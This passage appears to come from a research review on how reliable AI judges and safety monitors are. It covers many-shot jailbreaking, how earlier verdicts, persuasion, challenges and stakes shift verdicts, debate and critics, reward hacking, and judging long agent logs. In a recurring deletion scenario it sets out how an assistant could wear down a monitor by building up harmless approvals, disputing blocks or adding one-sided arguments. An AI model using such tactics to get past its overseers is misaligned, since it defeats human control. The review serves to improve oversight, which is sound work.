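Going from 1 example to 5 closes 80% of the gap to the final level $p_\infty$, and going from 5 to 50 closes another 18%. Adding examples can therefore have a large effect at first and very little later. But Claude 2.0's harmful replies were still increasing at 205 examples, so it was evidently still far from its final level.

### Replications and later models

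A separate group within the same team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests against Claude 2.0, while the best attack HarmBench's developers had tried on that model succeeded on 2%.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), the latter of whom also worked on the original paper, found the same power-law pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. But their fine-tuning changed the slope, which the earlier training had failed to do. On a test of whether the model would insult users, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer helped the attack. The two papers' results may differ because of the training data. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery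 trained with up to 65 and tested with up to 48, about the most that fitted in the context they used. They never tested the model on attacks longer than those it had seen in training, so it is unknown whether the slope stays flat for longer attacks.

There is little evidence on the newest models. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports no successes for the many-shot attack against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters blocked the inputs before they reached the model.

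### Examples or length

More examples also make the input longer, so a rising curve could be an effect of length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by filling inputs of the same length with different numbers of examples. In Llama and Qwen models, the attack success rate depended more on the length than on the number of examples. Harmless examples weakened the Llama models' refusals at least as much as harmful ones did, and meaningless text had about the same effect. In many tests, the success rate rose, fell and then rose again near the maximum length.

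This result may not contradict the 2024 results, because Kim and colleagues counted harmful replies to 50 requests, whereas the power law describes the probability of a particular reply. Most of their tests also included an instruction meant to weaken the model's refusals. With an ordinary instruction, the models resisted at most context lengths. The extra text may therefore have made the models worse at resisting the refusal-weakening instruction, without teaching them anything.

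The models had also changed, as Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. When Kim and colleagues tested a version from before its instruction and safety training, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones did not, much as in-context learning would predict. After that training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Too few models were tested to support a firm conclusion, but the results fit a simple explanation, that training against harmful examples suppressed one weakness and left another that depends on length.

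### Earlier verdicts in a judge's conversation

A judge differs from a model under attack in that its earlier verdicts are mostly correct and its training doesn't discourage approving the next item. One part of the 2024 work is close to judging, though. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, all five models gave the unwanted answer nearly every time after more than 128 examples. But all of those examples gave the unwanted answer too, unlike a normal record of verdicts.

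*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested 12 models as judges, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 84,088 calls. The models had to say whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each task had 21 test items, some clearly good, some clearly bad and some borderline. A model judged each item on its own, and then again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. Temkit supplied the earlier answers, which were all correct and were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

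The main result is a shift of about five percentage points. Temkit describes it as a pull toward the prevailing verdict, with an overall drift toward "no", but the paper's own formula and data indicate the opposite direction.

The formula measures the change in the share of "no" answers after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and in the share of "yes" answers after mostly-"yes" histories. A negative score after a mostly-"no" history therefore means the model answered "no" less often.

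| Earlier verdicts | Reported score | What the formula implies |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "Yes" rises by 11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | "Yes" rises by 10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" rises by 5.3 points |

The reported five points is the average of the middle column, which counts increases in "yes" as negative in two rows and positive in the third. The last column averages about nine points toward "yes". Other results in the paper also suggest a shift toward "yes". In a separate test on code, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering "yes" was 13% with no history and rose after both kinds of one-sided history. The paper also lists five borderline comments that the same model rejected ten times out of ten when it judged them alone. After ten mostly negative verdicts, it approved all five every time.

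Compared with a balanced history, a mostly-"no" history produced slightly more "yes" answers and a mostly-"yes" history produced fewer, so the judges moved away from the majority verdict rather than copying it. Perhaps borderline code looks better after a run of terrible code. The earlier items may also have shown the models what standard to apply, which would explain why even balanced histories had a large effect. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed, which matters most for a judge that has to block harmful actions.

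Temkit also reports that negative histories have a stronger effect. They changed the share of answers by an average of 16.9 points per item, regardless of direction, compared with 11.1 for positive histories, a ratio of 1.52. This difference in size holds under either reading, but if the formula is right, mostly-"no" histories produced more approvals.

### Which verdicts changed, and how many

History changed the majority answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and type of history. The figure was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Temkit estimates from the overall rate that a system judging 10,000 items would change about 1,500 verdicts, but the number depends on the items. A third of the test items were borderline by design, and most real workloads probably contain a smaller share.

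Items on which a model was already inconsistent moved more. The most inconsistent items had an average score of −0.135, compared with −0.041 for items that got the same answer in every baseline run. Some of the link between uncertainty and the size of the change is noise, since ten repeated answers to a close call will vary anyway, but the difference between the two averages is harder to explain by noise alone.

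Larger models tended to move less. The average effect was −0.34 standard deviations for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The effect was positive for the two Qwen3 models, but in the main analysis it was statistically significant only for the smaller one.

The average score stayed flat between 5 and 50 earlier verdicts. Temkit didn't test one to four, so the effect could have levelled off at any number up to five. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception in the separate test on code. Going from 5 to 50 verdicts raised its probability of answering "yes" by 4 points when the verdicts were mostly "no", and by 13 points when they were mostly "yes".

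Length explains only part of the effect. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts on code with 50 ordinary factual questions and answers, GPT-4.1 Nano's score moved from −0.30 to −0.05, no longer distinguishable from zero, and Llama's moved from −0.45 to −0.18. Earlier verdicts evidently have an effect beyond that of other text, at least in these two small models.

About 7% of the answers were unreadable, often because the model wrote "this depends" instead of "yes" or "no", and Temkit left them out. If all of them had gone against the finding, the overall effect would have shrunk from −0.17 to −0.025 standard deviations, which is almost nothing, and if all had gone the other way, it would have grown to −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, and leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, which gave many of the unreadable answers, made no difference to the overall effect. But these bounds apply to an average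 across different kinds of history, so they don't show how far each kind moved verdicts toward "yes".

### Judging each item afresh

Temkit mainly advises judging each item in a new conversation, at least when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. This advice holds whichever way the verdicts moved, because a judge that sees no earlier verdicts can't react to them. Separate conversations cost more, since the system can't reuse the processing of a shared one. Where that is too expensive, Temkit suggests using new conversations only for uncertain items and ordering the rest so that expected approvals and rejections alternate.

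The evidence for mixing is weaker. Temkit had three models judge all 21 items of a task in one conversation, so each model's history consisted of its own verdicts. The share of "no" answers rose steadily when the items were sorted from good to bad, but not when they were mixed. However, "no" was the right answer for the items at the end of the sorted list, so the share would have risen even if history had no effect. Compared with fresh conversations, only the mixed list produced a significant overall shift.

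A monitor can't always judge each request in isolation, because it has to see the user's earlier requests to recognise a decomposition attack. It doesn't necessarily need to see its own verdicts on them. In the deletion case, a designer could show the judge the session's earlier commands without the eleven "allow" decisions. Temkit's experiment always presented items and verdicts together, so it can't show how much omitting the verdicts would reduce the effect.

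### Two dose curves

Many-shot jailbreaking produced more harmful replies as the number of examples grew, while the effect of earlier verdicts stayed roughly the same from five verdicts onwards. The experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Many-shot jailbreaking | Earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reply to a request the model should refuse | Answer "yes" or "no" about an item |
| Examples | All show unwanted behaviour | Correct verdicts, one-sided or balanced |
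| Intent | An attacker chose them | Nobody was trying to get a particular verdict |
| Range | 1 to 256 | 5 to 50 |
| Models | Five from 2023 | Twelve, released from 2024 to 2026 |

The range of example counts alone doesn't explain the difference, because Claude 2.0's deceptive replies rose from 1.2% to 18.4% between 8 and 32 examples, well inside Temkit's range. The strength of the tendency that the examples must overcome may matter more. Safety training makes a harmful reply very unlikely, so overcoming it could take many examples, whereas a few may be enough to establish what counts as production-ready code. The toy model's curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, would fit the verdicts if judges reach their final level early.

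Measurement could also hide some growth. Most of Temkit's items got the same answer in every baseline run, and the probability a judge gives such an answer can fall a lot before its answer changes. Log-probabilities would show that fall, which is why Anil and colleagues used them.

An experiment to connect the curves would use the same judges and items while varying the number of earlier verdicts from none to several hundred, including one to four. It would compare correct verdicts with wrong ones, one-sided histories with balanced ones, and each history with neutral text of the same length. It would record the probability of approval separately for harmful and harmless items.

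If judges copy patterns, wrong approvals should make them steadily more likely to approve harmful items. If they mainly learn a standard from earlier cases, the first few correct verdicts should have most of the effect, and harmful items should stay blocked. The result matters in the deletion case because the assistant can easily get a long run of correct approvals by proposing harmless actions, but to get a run of wrong ones it would first have to get past the judge many times.

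## Experiments that add arguments, earlier scores or stakes

In the deletion case, the assistant could add a single sentence in favour of the deletion, which would barely lengthen what the judge reads. Researchers have tested such additions by keeping the judged text fixed and varying only a short passage about the text or the verdict. The effects range from almost none to reversing half of a judge's verdicts, and some judges moved away from the side the passage favoured. Added arguments made AI judges more accurate mainly when an independent critic supplied them and the judge checked the critic's claims.

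### Remarks about the stakes

In *Context Over Content* (2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues told judges how their verdicts would affect the model under review. Three open-weight judges (Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labeled the same 1,520 responses "safe" or "unsafe" under four conditions. The responses were of four kinds: safe answers, borderline harmful answers, refusals and overtly harmful answers. One condition didn't mention consequences. In the other three, the judge read that the model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

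On the two sets of responses meant to test safety, the DeepSeek-R1 judge showed the largest drop. It flagged 33.1% of one set of borderline answers when its prompt mentioned no stakes and 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions of users, a drop of 9.8 points. The threat of shutdown lowered the same figure by only 2.3 points, although the abstract presents the leniency as a response to threatened retraining or shutdown. On a third set, made up of answers to general questions, the prospect of release had a larger effect on DeepSeek-V3, which flagged 73.8% of the flawed answers without it and 61.3% with it.

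Most effects were much smaller. Across the two safety test sets, the share of responses flagged fell by an average of about 1.6 percentage points in the detailed results, less than the 2.2 to 3.5 points in the paper's summary. The drop was about 3.6 points for borderline answers and 1.5 for overtly harmful ones. Of 72 combinations of judge, response type, test set and message, 46 became more lenient, 16 became stricter and 10 didn't change. Some of the leniency reduced errors, as Qwen wrongly flagged 10.0% of the safe answers in one set without stakes in the prompt and 7.3% with them.

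A lenient verdict would benefit the model under review in all three cases, so the results are consistent with a judge that favours that model. But the comparison condition had no added remark, and an unrelated remark of the same length might have had a similar effect.

Only the DeepSeek-R1 judge wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of its reasoning records for words related to the stakes and found none, so they conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal the influence of the stakes. The zero count is surprising because the search list included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should turn up now and then in reasoning about drugs or weapons even if the judge ignored the stakes. A fault in the search could explain it, so it would be worth reading a sample of the records by hand.

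### Persuasion in an answer and after a verdict

People whose work is being judged usually can't edit the judge's instructions, but they can write what they like in the work. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added persuasive remarks to wrong solutions to maths problems without changing the mathematics. The remarks used seven kinds of appeal, such as flattery and claims of expert approval. Fourteen judges, including GPT-4o and several Qwen and Llama models, scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

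Among the four judges in the main results, a single appeal raised average scores by at most 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one problem set went from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two appeals raised one Qwen model's average by up to 10.6%. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Appeals raised the scores given by Llama 3.1 70B more often than those given by the 8B version.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable, but this overstates GPT-4o's vulnerability, since its scores fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and problem set. They counted any rise in the average score as a successful attack, and some rises of 1% or less may be noise. A more basic problem is that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the wrong solutions about 4 points out of 5 even without any persuasive appeal.

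If the judge can hold a conversation, an interested party can also dispute the verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When a challenge argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed. Claims that experts disagreed were the most effective challenges, reversing 74% of verdicts, more than challenges that offered reasons.

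The 49% figure can't show whether the judges followed the argument or were just unsteady. Every challenge opposed the judge's verdict, so even a random reversal counted as a move toward the side argued for. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a balanced version, in which they chose the side to argue for without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported it.

Two imaginary judges show why this helps:

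| | Unsteady judge | Steerable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the challenge opposes it | 20% | 40% |
| Changes its verdict when the challenge supports it | 20% | 0% |
| All verdicts changed in the balanced test | 20% | 20% |
| Verdicts for the side argued for, before the challenge | 50% | 50% |
| Verdicts for the side argued for, after the challenge | 50% | 70% |

The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts when challenged, but the share that agreed with the challenger fell from 51.3% to 49.4%. This suggests that the judges were unsteady but not steered overall, since steerable judges would have agreed with the challenger more often than before.

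These figures imply that opposing challenges reversed about 18% of verdicts in the balanced test, and supporting ones about 21%. Balance alone therefore can't explain why the reversal rate fell from 49%, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The 49% figure may depend heavily on how the challenger words the objection.

An unsteady judge is still open to manipulation if only one party can dispute its verdicts. In the deletion case, the assistant has no reason to dispute an "allow". If it disputes every "block" and the judge reverses a fifth of them, it gains approvals even though the judge has no tendency to side with it. The judge's stated confidence would be little use as a warning, because both models always reported between 70 and 100 out of 100. Under opposing challenges, 75% of the verdicts on which the two models had initially disagreed reversed, compared with 43% of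 the rest.

### Opinions from other judges and agents

Temkit's experiment used earlier verdicts on other items. A judge may also see an earlier score for the item it is grading, for instance when a system sends a rejected draft back for revision and then grades it again. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and reported an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

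Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when the note was included. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Such changes matter near a pass mark, and Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The drop also varied by type of work, averaging only 0.05 points for code reviews but roughly 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

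In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's rating. Without the note, the model put a probability of 93% on a score of 5. With it, the model put almost 100% on a score of 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Being told that the text had already failed may have lowered the rating, largely regardless of how badly it had failed. But the note also gave the number of the attempt, so the experiment can't show which part of the note caused the change.

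Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three classes for compliance with messaging rules. An older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it didn't see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. For each of the other 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label. It had classified 167 of these messages correctly without the label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%). A warning to disregard the earlier label prevented the overall loss of accuracy on these 219 messages, but a similar warning didn't reduce the drop in scores when GPT-4.1 graded a summary.

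Judges of multi-agent systems can also read other agents' answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), Guerra, Qu and Hu had an AI agent answer a question, read six simulated peer replies and answer again. Judges rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once with the peer replies shown and once without. Four small open-weight models served as both agents and judges, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini judged one of the three question sets.

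The judges reacted in opposite directions. On questions about common misconceptions, a statistical model of the ratings estimates that correct peer replies multiplied Mistral 7B's odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9, and that wrong ones divided those odds by the same factor. Correct replies lowered the odds and wrong ones raised them for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen2.5 7B's ratings barely changed. The answer under review could agree or disagree with the peers, so this pattern doesn't show that Mistral agreed with them. A judge might, for example, give an answer extra credit for disagreeing with six wrong replies.

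The peer replies changed the agents' answers too. When all six replies were wrong, the average probability that an answer endorsed the false claim, as estimated by a classifier, rose from 14% to 33%. If a judge reads the discussion and gives a low rating, a researcher can't tell from the rating alone whether the peers made the answer worse or made the judge stricter.

### When an argument is evidence

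A judge can be right to change its verdict after reading an argument, which may point to a line of code that the judge overlooked or a flaw in its reasoning. Even someone else's opinion can be informative. On its own, GPT-4.1 labelled 215 of the 441 business messages correctly (49%), and the older classifier had labelled 219 correctly, so GPT-4.1 had some reason to give weight to the classifier's labels. But a second opinion is less useful as a check when it relies on the first.

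Guerra and colleagues found a large benefit from adding text that settled the question, in this case the correct answer. The four open-weight judges gave ratings of 4 or 5 to 73.3% of known-correct answers without it and to 97.5% with it. The average gap between their ratings of known-correct and known-wrong answers also widened, from 1.59 points to 3.30.

For arguments, the test is whether they persuade more often when they are right. Suppose an adviser defends the right answer in half of all cases and the wrong answer in the other half. Let $a_R$ be the chance that the judge agrees when the adviser is right, and $a_W$ the chance that it agrees when the adviser is wrong. Then

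$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 a_R + \tfrac12(1-a_W) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a_R-a_W).$$

If the adviser is right half the time, and persuades the judge 90% of the time when right and 70% when wrong, the judge is 60% accurate. If a more eloquent adviser raised those figures to 98% and 88%, accuracy would fall to 55%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate. A skilled adviser can also win more verdicts without lowering accuracy, as the prosecutor did.

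Opposing challenges can make a usually correct judge less accurate overall, even if they are slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one. For answers that people had also compared, Dutta and Moharir's opposing challenges reversed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with the human preference and 45% of those that agreed with it. But 68% of the verdicts had agreed at the start, so most reversals (64%) were away from the human preference. By these figures, agreement with people would fall from 68% to about 55%.

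### Debate and one-sided advice

Debate is meant to widen the gap between $a_R$ and $a_W$ by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each with an incentive to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for a single answer, often one that the experimenter assigns at random.

In early experiments, judges were generally more accurate after debate than after one-sided advice, known as consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 with this result. In one of them, human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate among people assessing claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream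 views who were wrong both before and after the session, one-sided advice raised confidence by 20.0%, compared with 9.9% for debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest direct comparison, tested human and AI judges on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the lone adviser. Each judge answered a question with two possible answers before and after reading the arguments.

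| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | |

The gain from debate was statistically significant for people and for GPT-5.2. Gemma's loss and Claude Sonnet 4's loss after one-sided advice were also significant. Claude's loss after debate was similar in size but could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that debate was better for Claude than a single adviser.

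The 16-point rise overstates the result for people. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started slightly above it. Their final scores differ by only 9 points, and with 507 people spread over five versions of the experiment, that difference could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true or false general belief about each topic. One-sided advice lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raised it from 11% to 21% when it was false. This is roughly what one would expect if the judge sometimes gave in to an adviser who was right half the time. Debate instead slightly reinforced the judge's initial belief.

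Adding a second speaker doesn't cancel the effect of style either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or faulty logic. This style moved verdicts an average of 8.6 points toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might be smaller in a typical debate.

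### Critics for weaker AI judges

Debate can help an AI judge that is weaker than the system it judges, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic (the same model in a separate role) had no assigned side and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

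When the judge heard a critic as well as the defence, its macro-F1 rose by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from better recognition of wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected rose only slightly.

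The other two pairings showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could add little. The judges also did less of their own checking. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b verified the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the lack of gain came from weak critics or from judges checking less.

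A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the deletion case, the assistant's explanation is one-sided advice, which is one reason to remove it. Based on this experiment, another option is to ask an independent model for one critique of the command and have the judge check it.

Some judges may do better when advisers resolve their disagreement than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together before a judge decided. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but worsened them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. Perhaps the stronger judges learned something from the conflict between advisers.

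A critic may be more valuable when the judge's verdicts are used as the reward for training another model, because that model then has many chances to find what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7% versus 72.6%), but it persisted as training went on.

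The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, even those with correct solutions, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real error.

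## Judges tested on naturally long conversations and agent records

In practice, a judge's input grows because a conversation continues or an AI agent takes more steps. Recent judges agree fairly well with people about whether an agent finished its task, but they are much worse at finding where the agent went wrong in a very long record. Judges usually do better when they see more than the final state. It is harder to tell whether length itself causes errors, because long records also differ from short ones in other ways.

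### Medical conversations of two to eight turns

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour their own work, and whether this changes as a conversation gets longer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team each played a doctor in 200 scenarios, with another model as the patient. The same eight models then ranked the eight resulting conversations for each scenario, without being told which model had played the doctor. They ranked them after 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns, making 1,600 judgments at each length and 6,400 in total. Another 7,360 judgments covered answers to single medical questions.

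For each conversation, the researchers calculated bias by subtracting the rank given by the judge that had played the doctor from the average rank given by the seven other judges. If the others ranked a conversation fourth on average and the judge that had played the doctor ranked it third, the bias is +1.

| Turns shown | All eight judges | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
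| 2 | +0.57 | +0.77 | +1.05 | +0.10 |
| 4 | +0.53 | +0.73 | +0.67 | +0.46 |
| 6 | +0.62 | +0.87 | +0.67 | +0.64 |
| 8 | +0.61 | +1.20 | +0.65 | +0.47 |

Every judge favoured its own conversations at every length, but the average bias had no consistent relation to length (p = 0.17). The bias rose with length for some judges and fell for others, so length may still have affected individual judges.

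The rate at which a judge ranks its own conversation above a competitor's would have been a misleading measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 did so 51.6% of the time at two turns and 88.4% at eight, while Qwen 3.5 122B went from 72.6% to 29.9%. Most of these shifts reflect changes in the conversations. Qwen's conversations ranked first overall at two turns and last at eight, and its bias toward them stayed positive throughout.

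Telling the judges who wrote each answer made little difference. On 200 of the single questions, it lowered the average bias from 1.24 places to 1.15.

These conversations are still short, since an eight-turn conversation has only four turns from the doctor. Physicians haven't finished reviewing them, so the figures show how the judges compare with one another but not which judge was right.

### Finding errors in very long records

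Agent records can be far longer. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 records of agents researching questions or fixing software. The research records averaged about 287,000 tokens and the software records about 617,000, and the longest ran to 7.5 million. Human experts marked 841 errors in the records. Each judge received the entire raw record and had to list each error with its type and step.

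The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% for getting both right on the research records and 5.0% on the software records. The software records were too long for the context windows of three of the eight models. Scores fell as records grew, with a correlation of −0.38 between length and accuracy in locating errors. More reasoning helped on the research records, where OpenAI's o3 located 33.1% of errors at its lowest reasoning setting and 53.5% at its highest.

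In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same records. They compared GPT-5.4 reading a whole record at once with GPT-5.4 inside their own system, which checks steps separately and then looks for problems across the record. They work for Deepchecks, which develops evaluation software.

| GPT-5.4 | Right step, research | Right step and type, research | Right step, software | Right step and type, software |
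|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Step by step, plus checks across steps | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method matters more than the model, but the gap between methods probably overstates how much better GPT-5.4 understood the records. The score for finding the right step is the share of flagged steps that people had also marked. People marked errors in 39% of the research steps and 19% of the software steps, so a judge that flagged every step would have beaten GPT-5.4's whole-record scores. One likely reason for those low scores is that a judge reading the whole record has to copy a 16-character identifier for each faulty step, while a system that checks one step at a time does not. The gap was much smaller for recognising types of error, where F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.55 on research and from 0.50 to 0.70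 on software.

The score also doesn't count errors that a judge misses. The whole-record figures leave out the 6% of research records and 23% of software records that were too long for GPT-5.4, which may make those figures look better than they should.

Checking steps separately isn't enough either. In one record, an agent had to find two airflow figures from a YouTube video and made them up. Checks on single steps caught the invented figures and a malformed command, but missed irrelevant searches and the agent's failure to change its approach after repeated errors. Checks across steps caught those two problems but missed the malformed command.

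### Deciding whether an agent succeeded

Most benchmarks measure only whether the agent completed its task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 records of agents using websites, each with an expert's verdict. Two people labeled a subset of the records and agreed 89.3% of the time. Most AI judges read the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page.

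No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the records each judge called successful were failures. The best, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the real successes.

Newer judges make a different trade-off. On 292 of these records, Subramanian found that judges that write out their answers had a precision of 77% to 89% but recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. The small decision model Kev-4B recognised 88.0%, with a precision of 65.3%. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that a judge with 9 billion parameters scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93.5% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on the score cutoff for success.

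In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 combinations of model and judging method on 931 records of agents using phones, nearly all with 48 screenshots or fewer. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of the records before discussing their differences, so the best judges may be close to the highest accuracy these labels can measure.

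Judges recognise some types of error less reliably than others. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) covers about 225 records of agents doing industrial work. A judge and human reviewers showed at least moderate agreement on factual and procedural errors, but only slight agreement on faulty logic.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, started with transcripts of agents that had received harmful requests. An AI model made subtle edits so that each transcript either broke or met the grading criteria, which avoided relying on people to find the errors. A person checked the edits, and the judge then read the edited transcript.

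| Judge | Recognised the violation (of 16) | Recognised the corrected version (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed more violations than the others, but the difference is only three transcripts. The person had to rewrite parts of 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, so enlarging these tests would take a lot of manual work. Neither test varied the length of the record.

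### The whole record or part of it

A judge that sees only the end of a record can miss a fault completely. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted faults into correct runs, including four types that leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs at exactly the same rates because its input was identical. When the same model was told to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

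Real records give smaller gains. Wang and colleagues compared judging from the final screenshot alone with judging from up to 48 screenshots from the record. The extra screenshots raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points for GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 2 for GLM-4.6V. Most of the gain came from the first few added. GPT-5-mini scored 83.8% with one screenshot, 89.6% with eight and 90.8% with up to 48. Its score fell to 86.7% when the limit was raised to 192 and the total number of pixels was kept fixed. Since hardly any record had more than 48 screenshots, the drop must have come almost entirely from blurrier images.

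A judge given the whole record may still not use all of it. Wang and colleagues examined 48 records that at least four of five GPT-5-mini judges got wrong. In 12 of them, the agent had finished the task partway through, and the judges relied too heavily on the last screen.

Giving judges summaries has had mixed results. When judges got the last screenshot, a list of what was on it and a summary of the steps instead of the full set of screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6V did about as well, but GPT-5-mini did 8 points worse. In Lù and colleagues' tests on websites, Llama 3.3 had a precision of 52.5% when it read a summary of how the pages had changed and 67.7% when it read the actions and the final page. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the summary may not explain the whole gap.

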